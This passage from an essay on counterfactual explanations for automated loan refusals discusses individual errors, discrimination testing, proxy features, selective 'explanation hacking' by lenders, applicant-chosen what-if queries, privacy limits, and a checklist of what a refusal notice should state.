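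A second kind of error occurs when a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet would show him which pattern to dispute, but he would need medical knowledge to see why it doesn't apply to him. Our loan applicant could be in a similar position if they had done the same work for five years but the bank counted only one because a new company took over the business last year. The advice to wait 2.6 years would at least show them that their time in the job is worth disputing.

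Counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data. Suppose again that our applicant has held the job for four years and the bank's record is missing three of them. The applicant will notice the mistake at once if told that 3.6 years would have been enough, but not if told that $21,700 more income would have been enough, although both counterfactuals are equally valid. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records instead. People in the EU already have a right to see their data, and the Court of Justice pointed out that this right is separate from the right to an explanation. The bank should also show any figure it calculates, such as a debt-to-income ratio, because the formula can be wrong even when the raw data is correct.

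### Do counterfactuals identify what made the difference?

The case for counterfactuals is that they identify *difference-makers*, features without which the decision would have been different. Critics of algorithmic explanations, including Taylor (2024), say these explanations can miss the real difference-makers. Huang and Grote cite Baron's (2023) contrary result that counterfactual explanations can capture them under certain conditions.

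Running the model once more with a single feature changed shows whether that change alters the decision. If changing only a person's race alters it, that is close to what someone alleging direct discrimination has to show, and feature attributions can't provide this evidence.

Testing one feature at a time fails, however, when either of two features is enough for a rejection. Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone who isn't a white man. For a black woman, changing only race or only sex leaves the rejection in place, so neither seems to matter, but changing both reverses it. An auditor therefore has to test combinations, and with n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them, or 1,023 for ten features. Huang and Grote consider this a serious burden. It may be a small one for the bank, because each test takes a single run of the model and no search.

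Features missing from the model are a bigger problem. A lender's model may use postcode but not race, and where neighbourhoods are segregated, postcode can stand in for race. A counterfactual can't reveal this by changing race, because the model has no race feature. Comparing outcomes between groups can reveal it, but such comparisons now count for less under US lending rules. The revised Regulation B no longer refers to *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects on a group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says the revision takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the statute.

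Huang and Grote object that nothing ensures that the applicant receives the right counterfactual, though they don't dispute that it is good evidence. Their objection seems correct as long as the bank chooses which counterfactual to give.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

Suppose the bank's model gave white applicants an extra 1.5 points. A black applicant with the same figures as our applicant would get the loan with 2.6 more years in the job, and would also get it if they were white. A bank that reported only the first counterfactual would be telling the truth but concealing grounds for a lawsuit. It could do this without altering the explainer's output, by choosing an explainer that leaves race out.

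Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". Their remedy, as Huang and Grote describe it, is to give people the explanation that best helps them understand why they got the decision. Huang and Grote find this too weak, because an applicant refused mainly for a short time in the job should still be able to contest any influence of race on the decision, even a secondary one.

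As a safeguard, the bank could fix its selection rule before it sees any applications. The rule would cover the distance measure, the permitted changes, and the explainer and its settings, including any random starting values. An auditor could then rerun the explainer and check that the applicant received the counterfactual the rule produces. But a bank could choose a rule that keeps embarrassing features out of every explanation, so for each refusal it should also test whether changing protected features would reverse the decision, however distant the resulting counterfactuals are.

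Huang and Grote would instead let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Our applicant could ask what would have happened with five years in the job, counting the time before the takeover. The score would have been 2.4 + 2.5 − 1.2 − 3 = 0.7, so the bank would have approved the loan. An explainer looking for the smallest change would stop at 3.6 years and never test the five years that the applicant thinks is correct.

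People may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows every detail of their own life but not which one a doctor would need. Behm might not have realised that his condition had anything to do with the test. They therefore propose two kinds of help:

- a *model card*, a short document on how a model performs, extended to list the features that matter most on average;
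- a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who would help people to choose their questions and interpret the answers.

With only a few questions, a person could start with the most plausible suspicion or spread the questions over different kinds of feature.

No trial has tested the proposal yet, and case workers would be expensive. Huang and Grote also concede that people can use what they learn to game the model, and that already privileged people may find this easiest. Some critics think it unfair to expect more openness from algorithms than from institutions where humans decide. Others would have independent bodies certify models as safe, as they do with medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this would leave the individual with no part in the process, but they don't settle how much cost is acceptable. A bank could reduce the cost by offering case workers only to people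 who ask for a review.

### Misleading models and leaked information

Selecting counterfactuals honestly can't protect applicants if the model was built to mislead. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that developers can build a model whose counterfactuals make it look fair when it isn't. An auditor who sees only the explanations may find nothing wrong, so auditors need access to the model and the full decision process. In the EU, one route to this access is through a court or data protection authority, which can obtain protected information in a dispute.

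Each counterfactual also reveals something about the model, and with enough of them an outsider may be able to copy it or infer sensitive facts about people in the training data. Huang and Grote point to methods for preserving privacy in explanations, but these work only if the number of questions is limited, which makes it harder for an applicant to find an error. They suggest setting the limit according to what is at stake, so that someone contesting a mortgage refusal might get more questions than someone refused a €10 phone contract. Alternatively, a case worker or auditor could put more questions to the model inside the bank and give the applicant only the results that bear on the complaint.

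### A checklist for the notice

The notice should give the applicant enough information to follow the advice or dispute the refusal. The applicant must also be able to follow the advice before it expires. If the bank will honour its advice for only 12 months, telling our applicant to wait 2.6 years is useless. In a year they will have been in the job for two years and, with the same debt, will need an income of about $53,400, so the notice should give that figure.

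In the example below, the bank refuses the loan on 1 December 2026 and promises to honour its advice until the end of 2029, even if it retrains the model.

| Item | What our applicant's notice should state |
|---|---|
| The decision | The bank refused the loan, and whether a person reviewed the model's result |
| The data | Income $40,000, debt $12,000, one year in the job, and how to correct a mistake |
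| The main reasons | Short time in the job, and income |
| The changes | Either 3.6 years in the job or an income of $61,700 would be enough |
| What the bank held fixed | Each option assumes that the other figures stay the same. With a new employer, time in the job returns to zero and the income needed is $70,000 |
| How the bank chose these changes | The rule it used, any features it left out of the search, and that other combinations would also work |
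| How long the offer holds | Until 31 December 2029, and any events that would end it earlier |
| How to ask questions | How many other changes the applicant can test, and who can help |
| How to appeal | Whom to contact and by when, what evidence to send, who will review the case, and which outside authority takes complaints |
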